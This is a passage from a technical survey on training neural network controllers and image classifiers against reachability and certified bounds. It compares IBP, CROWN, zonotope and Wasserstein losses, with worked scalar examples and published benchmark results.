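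L_goal = Σ ‖(ub + lb)/2 − x_g‖

where the sum runs over the steps. Moving a box's centre one unit towards the goal reduces the sum by one, however far away the box is. Because every step counts, a controller that arrives early scores better than one that arrives late, and a straight path through an obstacle scores better than a detour. The width of the box makes no difference. A box 10 units wide that is centred on the goal scores zero.

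The size term adds up the volumes of the boxes, since the distance term ignores their size. A box's volume is the product of its widths, so the derivative with respect to one width is the product of all the others. When a box is thin, gradient steps therefore mostly shrink the side that is already short. For widths 2 and 0.01, the derivative is 0.01 for the long side and 2 for the short one. If one width is zero, the volume is zero and the other sides get no gradient. The volume's scale also changes quickly with the number of components. Halving every width of a six-component box divides its volume by 64.

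Adding the widths instead of multiplying them avoids both problems, because the derivative of the sum with respect to each width is 1. But the sum mixes units, such as metres and radians, so each component needs its own weight.

One term can provide a useful gradient where another is flat. If an enclosure covers an obstacle, the overlap length has zero gradient, but the volume term still shrinks the enclosure until one of its ends lies inside the obstacle, where the overlap gradient returns. A closed loop that contracts onto an unsafe point minimizes the volume term, which does not depend on position, but the overlap and distance terms do. However, if a box is very thin in one direction and long in another, neither the distance term nor the volume term shortens the long side, and the overlap term does so only if the box touches an obstacle.

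### Overlapping the goal and lying inside it

An enclosure that only overlaps the goal does not prove arrival, as explained earlier. Even if the exact reachable set overlapped the goal, this would prove only that some starting states arrive. A goal loss that reuses the overlap score with its sign reversed, so that more overlap lowers the loss, can therefore be low even when arrival is not proven.

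The overlap score can even prefer the worse enclosure. Take a goal that covers the interval [11.5, 12.5]. The enclosure [11.6, 12.4] proves arrival and overlaps the goal by 0.8. The enclosure [10, 13] proves nothing about arrival and overlaps it by 1.0, so a training run that maximises overlap will favour it. A score for containment would instead add up how far the enclosure sticks out on each side:

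max(11.5 − lb, 0) + max(ub − 12.5, 0)

This is 2.0 for the wide enclosure and 0 for the narrow one. It requires all trajectories to be in the goal at the same step, whereas a reach-avoid requirement may let each one arrive at its own time. Splitting the initial set relaxes this condition because the pieces can then arrive at different steps.

### Learning from a verifier without gradients

*Design-while-Verify* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is the conference version of a 2021 preprint by Wang and colleagues and adds experiments. Both versions define two alternative scores.

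The geometric score for safety is minus the size of the enclosure's overlap with the unsafe region or, if they don't overlap, the shortest distance between them. The score for the goal uses the same quantities for the goal region, with the opposite signs. Training tries to increase both scores. Even when the enclosure and the unsafe region are disjoint, the safety score keeps rising as they move farther apart. Wang and colleagues write that the loop is safe if and only if the safety score is positive. This holds for the exact reachable set, but for an enclosure, a positive score proves safety while a negative one may only reflect conservatism.

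The other score uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Wang and colleagues treat the last enclosure, the goal and the unsafe region as uniform distributions. Training minimises the distance from the last enclosure to the goal, minus its distance to the unsafe region. In one dimension, if the enclosure and the goal have the same centre, the distance between them is half the difference between their half-widths. For a goal with half-width 0.05, the distance is 0.05 for an enclosure with half-width 0.15 and 0.025 for a single point. Unlike the overlap score, this score penalises an enclosure that is too large for the goal.

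The Wasserstein score is computed only from the last enclosure, so it doesn't penalize collisions on the way to the goal. In one of the test problems, an oscillator, the straight line from the initial set to the goal runs through the unsafe box. The training loop catches such collisions because it continues until the whole chain of enclosures satisfies the requirement. Wang and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it is convex in the distribution and so has no poor local minima there, but it isn't convex in the controller's weights. Their theorem bounds the gap between a stationary point of training and the best possible distribution. However, the bound includes a term for how well small weight changes can reproduce the missing change in the distribution, which the theorem doesn't quantify.

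To estimate gradients by differences, Wang and colleagues chose a random perturbation p of the parameters θ and calculated

[d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)] / 2p

where d is the score. If we perturb each weight separately, this takes two verifier runs per weight. If we perturb all the weights together, two runs are enough, but each estimated derivative then also picks up the effects of all the other perturbations. In either case the method suits small controllers. In the 2021 version, the oscillator's controller had one hidden layer of two neurons, which makes nine parameters, and the car-following controller had two parameters.

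The search for guaranteed arrival starts once training has finished:

1. Cut the initial set into equal pieces.
2. Compute a chain of enclosures for each piece.
3. Keep a piece if, at some time, its enclosure lies wholly inside the goal.
4. Cut the remaining pieces more finely and repeat until the collection stops growing.

The loop is already safe from the whole initial set, and the collected pieces form the smaller set from which it also provably reaches the goal. The search can miss other starting states that reach the goal because the verifier is incomplete.

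The 2022 version compares the method with stochastic value gradients (SVG), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a model of the dynamics, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), one that doesn't. Neither uses a verifier during training. The percentages come from simulations from 500 random starting states.

| System | Training | Updates | Stayed safe | Reached the goal | Verifier's result |
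|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | Verifier in the loop | 62–64 | 100% | 100% | Reach-avoid |
| | SVG | 401 | 91% | 91% | Unsafe |
| | DDPG | 13,600 | 99.8% | 99.8% | Unknown |
| Oscillator | Verifier in the loop | 9–12 | 100% | 100% | Reach-avoid |
| | SVG | 388 | 98.2% | 98.2% | Unsafe |
| | DDPG | 13,700 | 100% | 79.2% | Unknown |
| Three-component system | Verifier in the loop | 6–42 | 100% | 100% | Reach-avoid |
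| | SVG | 295 | 100% | 100% | Reach-avoid |
| | DDPG | 9,000 | 96% | 3.6% | Unsafe |

The method needs more computation than its update counts suggest, because each update runs the verifier. An update took 6 seconds for the car and up to 516 seconds for the oscillator, so training took between several minutes and about an hour. The initial sets were also small. The oscillator's was a square with sides of 0.02, and its goal was a square with sides of 0.1. On the third system, one of the ordinary methods also produced a controller that passed verification.

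With the geometric score, the search proved arrival at the goal for only 60% of the oscillator's initial set, although all 500 simulated runs arrived. With the Wasserstein score, it proved arrival for the whole set. This is consistent with overlap being a weak goal score, but one system is not enough evidence to be sure.

Making the verifier tighter had little effect on total training time, because training needed fewer updates but each took longer. For the oscillator, training took about 9 updates of 516 seconds each with ordinary settings and 7 updates of 780 seconds each with tighter ones. The 2021 version reported a similar pattern, with 55 updates of 86 seconds each under ordinary settings and 40 of 115 seconds each under tighter ones.

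That version also reports a failure on car following, which needs hard braking and then acceleration, so the action has to change sharply with the state. With a neural controller and 75 steps, the enclosures became so loose that perturbing the weights sometimes left them unchanged, and the estimated gradient was then zero. Wang and colleagues worked around this by training a neural controller for the first 6 steps, to avoid the unsafe region, and a linear controller for the next 50, to reach the goal.

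### Training on the bounds alone

Chaudhury and colleagues replaced the difference estimates with exact gradients through CROWN. They start from random weights and use no reward signal, so the controller learns the whole task from the enclosures. Each training iteration bounds the reachable states one step at a time, from the initial set to the horizon.

The main test was a reach-avoid task for a unicycle, with a horizon of 24 steps. The vehicle starts near (0, 1), with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each component, and must reach a goal centred at (7, 7) while avoiding obstacles centred at (2, 4) and (8, 2). The loss combined distance to the goal, overlap with the goal, overlap with the obstacles, and volume. The neural controller had three hidden layers and about 1,200 parameters. It trained for 20,000 iterations, or 480,000 one-step bound computations, and its enclosures avoided both obstacles.

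The printed weights for this experiment are −15 for overlap with the obstacles and +20 for overlap with the goal. Minimising that loss would steer the system towards the obstacles and away from the goal, so the signs are probably reversed. In the quadrotor experiment described below, and in a second unicycle experiment, overlap with the goal correctly has a negative weight.

Difference gradients did not work well on the unicycle, with either an affine or a neural controller. They did work on Wang and colleagues' Van der Pol oscillator, where training took 187.60 seconds with difference gradients and 44.52 seconds with gradients through CROWN. Chaudhury and colleagues report this in a footnote, for one system. They also say that their difference-gradient runs used a slightly different loss, which may explain some of the gap on the unicycle.

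The second unicycle experiment is the comparison described earlier, in which two controllers drove almost identically but the one with the heavier penalty on volume had much tighter bounds. The volume weights were 4 and 0.05, and the weight on overlap with the goal was −15. These weights explain why the bounds differed. Suppose for simplicity that the overlap and volume terms both count only the vehicle's position. With the larger volume weight, each unit of area inside the goal changes the loss by 4 − 15 = −11, and each unit outside it adds 4, so the best box fills the goal without extending past it. With the smaller weight, each unit outside the goal adds only 0.05, so the loss barely penalizes a box that extends past the goal.

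This is good evidence that the volume term affects the bounds more than the behaviour, but it comes from one pair of controllers, and the paper plots the difference without reporting the widths. Chaudhury and colleagues expect that bounding the controller with the smaller volume weight about as tightly would take much more computation, for example to split the initial set or bound several steps at once.

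The largest test was a simplified quadrotor with six state components (three positions and three velocities) over 20 steps, with a goal at (3, 3, 3) and two spherical obstacles. The obstacle terms use the point of the box nearest to the obstacle's centre. One term squares this point's depth inside the obstacle and has a weight of 500. The other does the same with the obstacle's radius increased by 1 and has a weight of 100.

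A squared penalty has no slope at the obstacle's surface, and the enlarged radius compensates for this. If only the first term opposed the goal term (weight 50), the two would balance with the box 0.05 inside the obstacle. The second term pushes with a force of 200 at the surface, four times the pull of the goal term, and so keeps the box well clear. It also pushes the box away from the goal itself. One obstacle has a radius of 0.3 and its centre is 1 unit from the goal, so the goal lies within the enlarged radius of 1.3. For a box that has shrunk to a point, the second term and the goal term balance 0.05 away from the goal, on the far side from the obstacle.

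These terms also have zero gradient when the box contains the obstacle's centre. The nearest point is then the centre itself, so small changes in the box's limits don't change the penalty. In that case, training relies on the volume term, which has a weight of 40, to shrink the box.

After 3,000 iterations, the quadrotor's enclosures avoided both obstacles at all 20 steps, and the sampled trajectories moved to the goal. Proving that the quadrotor reaches the goal would require the last enclosure to lie inside the goal region. Chaudhury and colleagues do not report that it did, and this would be hard to achieve because the starting positions already fill a cube as large as the goal region. They also use a loss term that encourages successive enclosures to coincide, to obtain an invariant set.

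Training on the bounds alone uses the centre of a box to represent the loop's behaviour, but if the enclosure is loose on one side, that centre may be a state that no trajectory visits. Shen and Chou avoid this by keeping an ordinary loss on data, which measures how well the controller tracks a reference trajectory, and adding a penalty on the size of the certified sets. Tracking then determines the behaviour, and the size penalty mainly selects among controllers that track about equally well. This requires a reference trajectory, which the unicycle task did not provide. Shen and Chou also lengthen the horizon and enlarge the uncertainty gradually during training.

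### Sets that are not convex

A box fits some regions badly. Any box that covers an L-shaped safe region, for example, also covers the missing corner. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) uses *hybrid zonotopes*, which are zonotopes in which some coefficients can only be −1 or 1 and the coefficients must satisfy linear equations. Each choice of −1s and 1s gives one convex piece, so a hybrid zonotope can describe a union of many pieces. It can also describe the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network, because the two-valued coefficients indicate which ReLUs are active. Each ReLU adds four ordinary coefficients, one two-valued coefficient and three equations, so the size of the description grows linearly with the number of ReLUs.

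Their loss measures how far the input set would have to shrink before its outputs stop touching the unsafe region. Let r* be the smallest scale at which the outputs still touch it. The loss is

1 − r*

If r* is greater than 1, the input set would have to grow before a collision could occur, so the network is safe.

In the lane example, controller B maps an offset x to 1.5x, so the initial set [−0.5, 0.5] leads to [−0.75, 0.75], which exceeds the limit of 0.7. The outputs first touch the limit at the scale r* = 0.7/0.75 ≈ 0.93, which gives a loss of 0.07. Controller A maps x to 0.5x, so r* is 2.8 and the loss is −1.8. Unlike the overlap scores, this loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

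Finding r* exactly requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables can take only discrete values. Its solution can stay the same when the weights change slightly, so its gradient is often zero. Chung and Kousik therefore let the two-valued coefficients take any value between −1 and 1, add a small smoothing term, and differentiate the solution of this easier problem to update the weights. The easier problem permits more combinations, so apart from the effect of the smoothing term, it gives a smaller r* and a larger loss. Every five iterations they also solve the exact problem to decide whether to stop, because it can show that the network is safe well before the approximate loss becomes negative.

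The main timing test used a function-approximation network with two inputs and two outputs rather than a controller, and trained it until its outputs avoided an unsafe square. With 20 neurons, training took 0.11 seconds, compared with 1,598 seconds for an earlier method of the same kind. With 240 neurons, it took 48 seconds, almost all of it spent on matrix inversions for the gradient.

Chung and Kousik tested the loss in closed loop, but only for a single step and with a controller of three neurons. The system was a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the controller sets. The task was to make a known non-convex safe set forward invariant, so a proof had to cover only one step. Training succeeded after 625 iterations in 12.6 seconds, but it failed to converge with a higher learning rate or a simpler optimiser.

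In a second demonstration, a drifting car had to park. The network chose the parameters of the whole manoeuvre once, from the starting position and without feedback, and a second network predicted the resulting path. The guarantee also depends on a bound on the prediction error, which Chung and Kousik estimated by sampling.

In *ShardNet*, the same two researchers have since argued against relying on a loss for safety, because it competes with the performance objectives and training may not converge (Chung and Kousik, 2026). They instead build safety into the controller's architecture with a final layer that moves the network's output to the nearest point of one of several permitted convex regions. The output is therefore safe at every stage of training, and the loss only has to measure performance. The method needs a set of states, known in advance, within which some permitted action can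 always keep the system. On double integrators, the resulting controllers stayed safe throughout their verified sets and had a third of the performance loss of an earlier method that repairs networks.

### Training towards sets computed in advance

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) also computes its sets from the dynamics alone, without a controller, but it uses them as training targets. A *backward reachable set* contains states from which some permitted action leads into a target set. Suppose that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with u between −0.1 and 0.1, and that the goal is [−0.1, 0.1]. The system can reach the goal in one step from any state in [−0.2, 0.2] and in two steps from any state in [−0.3, 0.3]. A controller that moves the state from each set into the next smaller one will reach the goal.

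A backward set must contain only states from which success is possible, so it may be too small, whereas an enclosure may be too large. The paper computes backward sets as zonotopes around a planned trajectory, inside the safe region, and shrinks each target to allow for disturbances.

For a state x in the set for step k, the training program computes where the controller sends it and expresses the result as a distance d from the centre of the next set, scaled so that d ≤ 1 means that the state has arrived inside. The loss for that state is

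d + 0.1 exp(max(d − 1, 0))

In the small example, suppose the state is 0.25 with two steps left and the controller does nothing. The next set has half-width 0.2, so d = 1.25 and the loss is 1.38. The action −0.05 would reduce d to 1. The loss keeps falling as d drops below 1, inside the next set, because states near the centre leave more room for error.

The program uses a separate network for each step and averages this loss over 70 sampled states per step. No gradient passes through more than one step of the dynamics, and the program never bounds the network's output over a set. Training therefore avoids the conservatism of the enclosures and the extra computation of a long horizon, but it provides no proof, since 70 good samples do not show that every state in the set arrives in the next one. The paper acknowledges that the trained controller has no formal guarantee of safe tracking.

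It uses a statistical check instead. For each of three planned trajectories of a simulated car, all 1,000 test runs avoided the obstacles and reached the goal. *Conformal prediction*, a method for estimating the probability of a new result from past ones, gives at least a 99.9% chance that another run will succeed. This applies to runs drawn at random in the same way as the tests, so a small group of starting states could still always fail.

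A formal proof may still be possible, because the backward sets divide the problem into single steps. The paper rejects formal verification for long trajectories because existing tools do not scale to them, but a verifier could check each set separately, showing that the controller sends all of it into the next one. If every check succeeded, the whole trajectory would be safe. The verifier would never need to chain enclosures, so the looseness of one check would not carry over to the next.

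## How loose bounds change what the controller learns

Both the true reachable set and the amount by which an enclosure exceeds it depend on the controller's weights. An update that lowers a bound loss may therefore improve the loop's behaviour or only make the loop easier to bound. The two effects often occur together, but when they conflict, training produces a different controller from the one that minimises the true worst case.

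### Three sources of looseness

The crude verifier in the lane example bounded state and action separately, so it lost the dependence between them. *Failing with Grace* (2021), which retrains neural controllers for a simulated robot, computes its sets the same way. It divides the state space into cells and encloses the controller's outputs over each cell. It then takes the Minkowski sum of the cell and this enclosure, which is the set of all sums of a state from the cell and an action from the enclosure. The resulting set is at least as wide as the cell, even if the controller moves every state in the cell to the same point.

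The same limit applies to any linear plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) if we bound the action separately. With state radii r and action radii s, the next radii are |A|r + |B|s. The controller affects only s, which cannot be negative, so no controller can make the box smaller than |A|r, its size under a constant action.

*Wrapping* is the growth that comes from storing a tilted set as a box, as in the earlier example where each 45-degree rotation multiplied the radius by 1.41. If that loop also shrinks the state's length by 20% per step, every trajectory spirals into the origin, but the enclosure still grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.41 = 1.13 per step. In a loop that does not rotate and shrinks the state by only 10% per step, the enclosure shrinks by 10% too. A loss on box size is therefore lower for the second loop, even though it converges more slowly, so wrapping biases training against oscillating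 motion. Chaudhury and colleagues box the state after every step, so their loss has this bias.

*Relaxation error* comes from the straight lines that enclose each unstable ReLU, and it remains even if the program keeps every linear relation between state and action. Wang and colleagues' verifier has a similar error because it replaces the neural controller with a polynomial plus an error bound. It treats the error as an external disturbance, which shows how the error accumulates. If x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e, with e between −ε and ε, the error's contribution to the half-width never exceeds 2ε, because each step halves the error left from earlier steps. If the factor is 0.9, the limit is 10ε. A strongly contracting controller therefore suppresses old relaxation errors, so the bias in training is useful here.

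### A controller with one weight

Controller A from the lane example, with an adjustable gain, shows how these errors change the result of training. The plant is again x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and the controller is

u = −k(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

which equals −kx. The gain k is the only weight, and x starts between −r and r. After one step, the true half-width is |1 − k|r. It is smallest at k = 1, which brings every state to zero at once.

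Interval bounds give a half-width of (1 + k)r, which is smallest at k = 0, where the controller does nothing. The looseness comes entirely from ignoring the dependence between the state and the action, since the interval for the action, [−kr, kr], is exact.

CROWN keeps the dependence. With a general gain, the upper limit found earlier for controller A becomes

x(t+1) ≤ (1 − k(α + ½))x + kr/2

The half-width is therefore

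(|1 − k(α + ½)| + k/2) r

The last term, k/2, is relaxation error. Wrapping plays no part, because a set with one component has no tilt. The result now depends on the lower slope α:

- With α = 0, the half-width is r for every k from 0 to 2. A stronger controller reduces the first term by exactly as much as it adds relaxation error, so the gradient is zero.
- With α = ½, it is (|1 − k| + k/2)r, which is smallest at k = 1.
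- With the best α for each k, it is the larger of (1 − k)r and kr/2, for k up to 2. Below k = 2/3 the best slope is 1 and the bound is exact. Above that, α = 1/k − ½ makes the first term vanish and leaves the relaxation error. The minimum is at k = 2/3.

When the input range is symmetric about zero, the usual CROWN rule uses a lower slope of 0, and the zonotope relaxation uses ½. The table also gives the half-width after five steps at k = 0.5, where a new interval is computed after each step.

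| Bound | Half-width after one step, k from 0 to 1 | Gain that minimises it | True half-width at that gain | After five steps, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (1 − k)r | 1 | 0 | 0.03r |
| Intervals | (1 + k)r | 0 | r | 7.6r |
| CROWN, lower slope 0 | r | Any from 0 to 2 | Between 0 and r | r |
| CROWN, lower slope ½ | (1 − k/2)r | 1 | 0 | 0.24r |
| CROWN, best slope | The larger of (1 − k)r and kr/2 | 2/3 | 0.33r | 0.03r |

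Optimised slopes never give a looser bound than a fixed slope of ½, yet minimising the optimised bound gives a weaker controller. A tighter bound can thus have its minimum in a worse place. Whether this counts as a distortion depends on the final verifier. If that verifier is CROWN with optimised slopes, k = 2/3 is the right answer, because it gives the smallest provable half-width, r/3, compared with r/2 for k = 1. But if the verifier also splits the initial set at zero, both ReLUs become stable and the bound is exact for every k, so training has reduced the gain by a third without improving the final bound.

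Most training also includes a task cost. Take (1 − k)², which is smallest at k = 1, so the task and the true worst case agree. Set r = 1 and add the optimised bound with weight λ. Above k = 2/3 the bound rises with slope ½, so its pull on the gain is λ/2 and the task cost pulls the other way with 2(1 − k). They balance at

k = 1 − λ/4

The gain k falls as λ grows until it reaches 2/3 at λ = 4/3. It stays there for larger λ because, below 2/3, the bound improves as k rises. With interval bounds, the learned gain is 1 − λ/2, which reaches zero at λ = 2. The true half-width is λ/2, so putting more weight on the safety term steadily worsens the true worst case. With a fixed slope of ½, the gain stays at 1 for every λ.

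The distortion grows with the horizon. After five interval steps at k = 0.5, the bound is 243 times the true half-width. Its derivative with respect to k is about +25, while that of the true half-width is −0.31. With one step and λ = 1, interval training gives a gain of 0.5. Getting the same gain from a loss on the fifth enclosure requires λ of about 0.04. A weight chosen for a short horizon can therefore be far too large for a longer one.

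### The paradox of certified training

Most of the evidence on how bounds affect training comes from image classifiers, where the initial set is a small box around an image. A radius of 2/255, for example, lets each colour value change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst classification loss in the box.

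Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds often train worse networks. They trained the same small network on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset, radius 0.3) with five relaxations, using each one for both training and certification. They measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of the share of inputs certified against radius.

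| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox: exact linear layers, intervals for unstable ReLUs | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP: intervals inside the network, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox did worse than IBP even though it is strictly tighter. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the best network for a strictly tighter relaxation has at least as high a certified accuracy as the best network for the looser one, so gradient descent must have failed to find better weights for hBox.

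They name two reasons. One is *discontinuity*, meaning that the bound jumps when CROWN switches its lower slope. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, illustrate this with a single neuron, y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. CROWN's lower bound on y is w when w is between 0 and 1, and 1 when w is zero or negative. If training minimises this bound from w = 0.5, it decreases w, and the bound falls towards 0, then jumps to 1 when w reaches zero. The bound stays at 1 for all smaller w, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't move w back.

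The other reason is *sensitivity*, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient. The IBP bound is then piecewise linear in δ. The CROWN and zonotope bounds are ratios of polynomials, with a worst-case degree of 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Such functions can have many poor local minima.

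Among the five relaxations, only IBP is both continuous and insensitive. This fits the explanation, but five cases are weak evidence. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment by altering IBP itself. When they widened the interval before every ReLU by 2 on each side, certified accuracy was 73.4%. They then used a version that widened the interval by less but whose bounds jumped as the weights changed. With few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 78.3%, so the tighter bounds helped more than the discontinuity hurt. With many jumps, it fell to 11.3%, about chance level for ten digits.

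Balauca and colleagues tested the explanation by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps. One of their algorithms estimates the gradient by evaluating the loss at pairs of opposite perturbations, much as Wang and colleagues do for controllers. All the networks were checked with the same complete verifier. On MNIST at radius 0.1, ordinary training gave a certified accuracy of 91.23% with IBP and 90.04% with CROWN. With smoothing, CROWN reached 91.53% and IBP fell to 87.02%. On a smaller network, smoothed training reached 85.15% with optimised slopes and 85.00% with CROWN's usual slopes, while ordinary training reached 82.46% with IBP and 68.47% with CROWN.

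At larger radii, IBP with ordinary gradients still did better than smoothed CROWN, with 77.23% against 74.28% on MNIST at radius 0.3. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require stronger regularisation, and that the paradox may have other causes. So smoothing resolves the paradox at small radii, on the small and medium networks they had enough compute to test.

### What IBP does to the network

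IBP-trained networks are easy to bound because training has restricted their weights, and this restriction lowers clean accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) is a benchmark that reimplements and retunes the main methods in one library. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, its network reached a clean accuracy of 91.27% with ordinary training and 67.49% with IBP training at radius 2/255.

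Some of this drop in accuracy also occurs with *adversarial training*, which uses no bounds. It searches each box for an input that the network gets wrong, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), and trains on that input. At 2/255 it reached a clean accuracy of 88.67%, and the strongest attacks failed on 72.41% of the test images. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The best certified networks in the benchmark had clean accuracies of about 79%. Training for robustness to attacks thus lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points, and making the network provable lowered it by roughly 10 more. At 8/255 the two drops were about 13 and 24 points. The adversarially trained networks resemble the lane-keeping controllers of Wu and colleagues, which were also safe in nearly every simulation but hard to verify.

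Mao and colleagues measure the restriction by *propagation tightness*. They replace the network near an input with a linear function, then divide the radius of the best possible bound by the IBP radius. A ratio near 1 means that IBP is almost exact. IBP drops the signs of the weights, so for a chain of linear layers the ratio is near 1 when the contributions to each output do not cancel. At small perturbation radii, the networks with higher certified accuracy had lower ratios, so training had restricted them less. At large perturbation radii, the pattern was unclear, and reducing the restriction carelessly could hurt.

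The scalar loop has the same ratio, |1 − k|/(1 + k), which is 1 at k = 0, one third at k = 0.5, and 0 at k = 1. Feedback control works by using the action to cancel the state's deviation, so the weights that make IBP exact give a controller that does not respond to the state.

IBP training also turns neurons off, since a ReLU that always outputs zero adds no uncertainty. On MNIST, Mao and colleagues found that newer methods turned off more neurons than IBP at radius 0.1, with better accuracy, but fewer at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, every certified method had difficulty keeping neurons active at the larger radius. A classifier can still work with many inactive neurons, but in a small controller, a neuron that is off throughout the initial set provides no feedback there.

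### Losses that mix attacks and bounds

An attack finds one bad input, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst case. The IBP loss is an upper bound, and usually a very loose one. Current methods train on something in between:

- SABR searches for a bad input, then applies IBP to a smaller box around that input instead of the whole region.
- MTL-IBP adds the two losses in fixed proportions, (1 − τ) × attack loss + τ × IBP loss.
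- AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the attack loss. A second network, trained only against attacks, supplies target probabilities, and the certified network learns to reproduce them on attacked images.

None of these losses is a sound upper bound on the worst case. This does not affect the final certificate, so researchers can choose a loss based on how well it trains the controller.

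The IBP term needs only a small weight. Melis and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, with eight weights between 0.05 and 0.0005. As the weight decreased, clean accuracy rose, and at first certified accuracy rose too. Below a certain weight, certified accuracy collapsed while accuracy under attack kept rising. The largest weights had therefore lowered accuracy by making the network easier to verify than was useful.

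Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, question the usual comparisons of certified training methods. Each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single result per method can mislead. For each method and benchmark, they searched 300 settings to find a *Pareto front*, the set of results in which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The columns for Kaulen and colleagues show one point from each front, chosen for comparison with an earlier published result.

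| Training method | Mao and colleagues, 2/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, 2/255 | Mao and colleagues, 8/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 55.11 / 33.77 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

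AD-CERT reports 79.21% standard and 65.08% certified accuracy at radius 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. These are the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in its comparison. SortNet, a network whose output cannot change faster than its input, reaches a higher certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255.

At 2/255, CROWN-IBP now clearly beats plain IBP, so the paradox is partly a matter of tuning. CROWN-IBP can move gradually from CROWN bounds to interval bounds during training. Kaulen and colleagues found that the best final mixture kept more of the CROWN bounds at 2/255 but was almost pure IBP at 8/255. At 8/255, all the certified accuracies in the table lie between about 33% and 35%, and they conclude that progress there has stalled.

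All these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use to report results, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate images instead, the resulting front was worse every time.

### What should carry over to closed loops

The freedom to train on an unsound loss should carry over fully to control. A mixed loss could search the initial set for the state whose trajectory comes closest to the unsafe region, and add a small bound term. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) does something similar for a one-step condition, using PGD to find states that violate the condition the verifier will check and penalising the violations there. It also trains a storage function (a certificate) together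 with the controller, so it is an example of certificate learning too. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines a nominal term with a set term. Its critic, the network that estimates future reward, learns from a weighted sum of the squared error at the centre of a zonotope and a robustness loss.

Certified training also tends to leave fewer unstable ReLUs. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many in an IBP-trained network as in one trained with a strong adversarial method. This should help in a closed loop too, because a stable ReLU adds no relaxation error at any step, whichever linear bound the verifier uses.

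The finding from classifier training that plain IBP trains best is the result least likely to transfer to control. Training can adapt all of a classifier's layers until intervals describe it well. A closed loop also includes the plant, which training cannot change and which adds the effects of the state and the action. As shown above, if we bound the action separately from the state, no controller can make the enclosure of a linear plant smaller than |A|r, so the enclosure will not contract unless the plant contracts by itself. IBP is still adequate for a plant that is already strongly stable, or for a task over a few steps with a wide safety margin.

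CROWN-IBP is a more promising compromise for control. Intervals can supply the ranges inside the controller with little computation, and one linear pass through both the controller and the plant can then keep the cancellation between state and action. The main weakness would be the interval ranges, because if they are too wide, more ReLUs become unstable and the relaxation error grows.

Discontinuity and sensitivity should matter at least as much in control. A jump in the enclosure at an early step moves every later enclosure. IBP also loses part of its advantage, because its low sensitivity was established for changes in the first layer's weights, and a closed loop reuses every weight at every step. In the scalar example, the interval bound after T steps is (1 + k)^T r, a polynomial of degree T in the gain. Smoothing could help, and it may be more practical for controllers than for classifiers.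 Balauca and colleagues' gradient-free method needs about two loss evaluations per weight in each update to cover every direction. That is too many for their image networks but would be about 2,400 evaluations for the unicycle controller of Chaudhury and colleagues. Balauca and colleagues suggest using the bounds that take the most computation for small safety-critical networks, such as those in aircraft control.

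It's harder to say whether classifier results at small or large radii are the better guide to closed loops. A classifier's radius is fixed, but in a closed loop each enclosure is the input region for the next step. If the loop contracts, the regions stay small, and at small radii tighter bounds have trained better classifiers. If the enclosures grow, later steps reach the range where classifiers needed IBP's strong regularisation. Depth is a reason to prefer tight bounds, since Balauca and colleagues expect looseness to grow quickly with depth and 80 steps of a loop form a very deep network. From the scalar example, I would guess that interval regularisation does not make up for losing the feedback, but no classifier result tests this.

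Performance may suffer less in control. In the scalar example, the same gain minimizes both the task cost and the true worst case, so all the lost performance comes from relaxation error. Many tracking tasks are similar, because a loop that contracts towards its reference follows it well and is easier to bound. The unicycle controllers with different volume weights drove almost identically, which is consistent with this. Performance should suffer more when the task requires sharp changes in the action, as in the car-following task where Wang and colleagues' neural controller failed over 75 steps. In that task, smoothing the controller to make it provable would also remove the hard braking.

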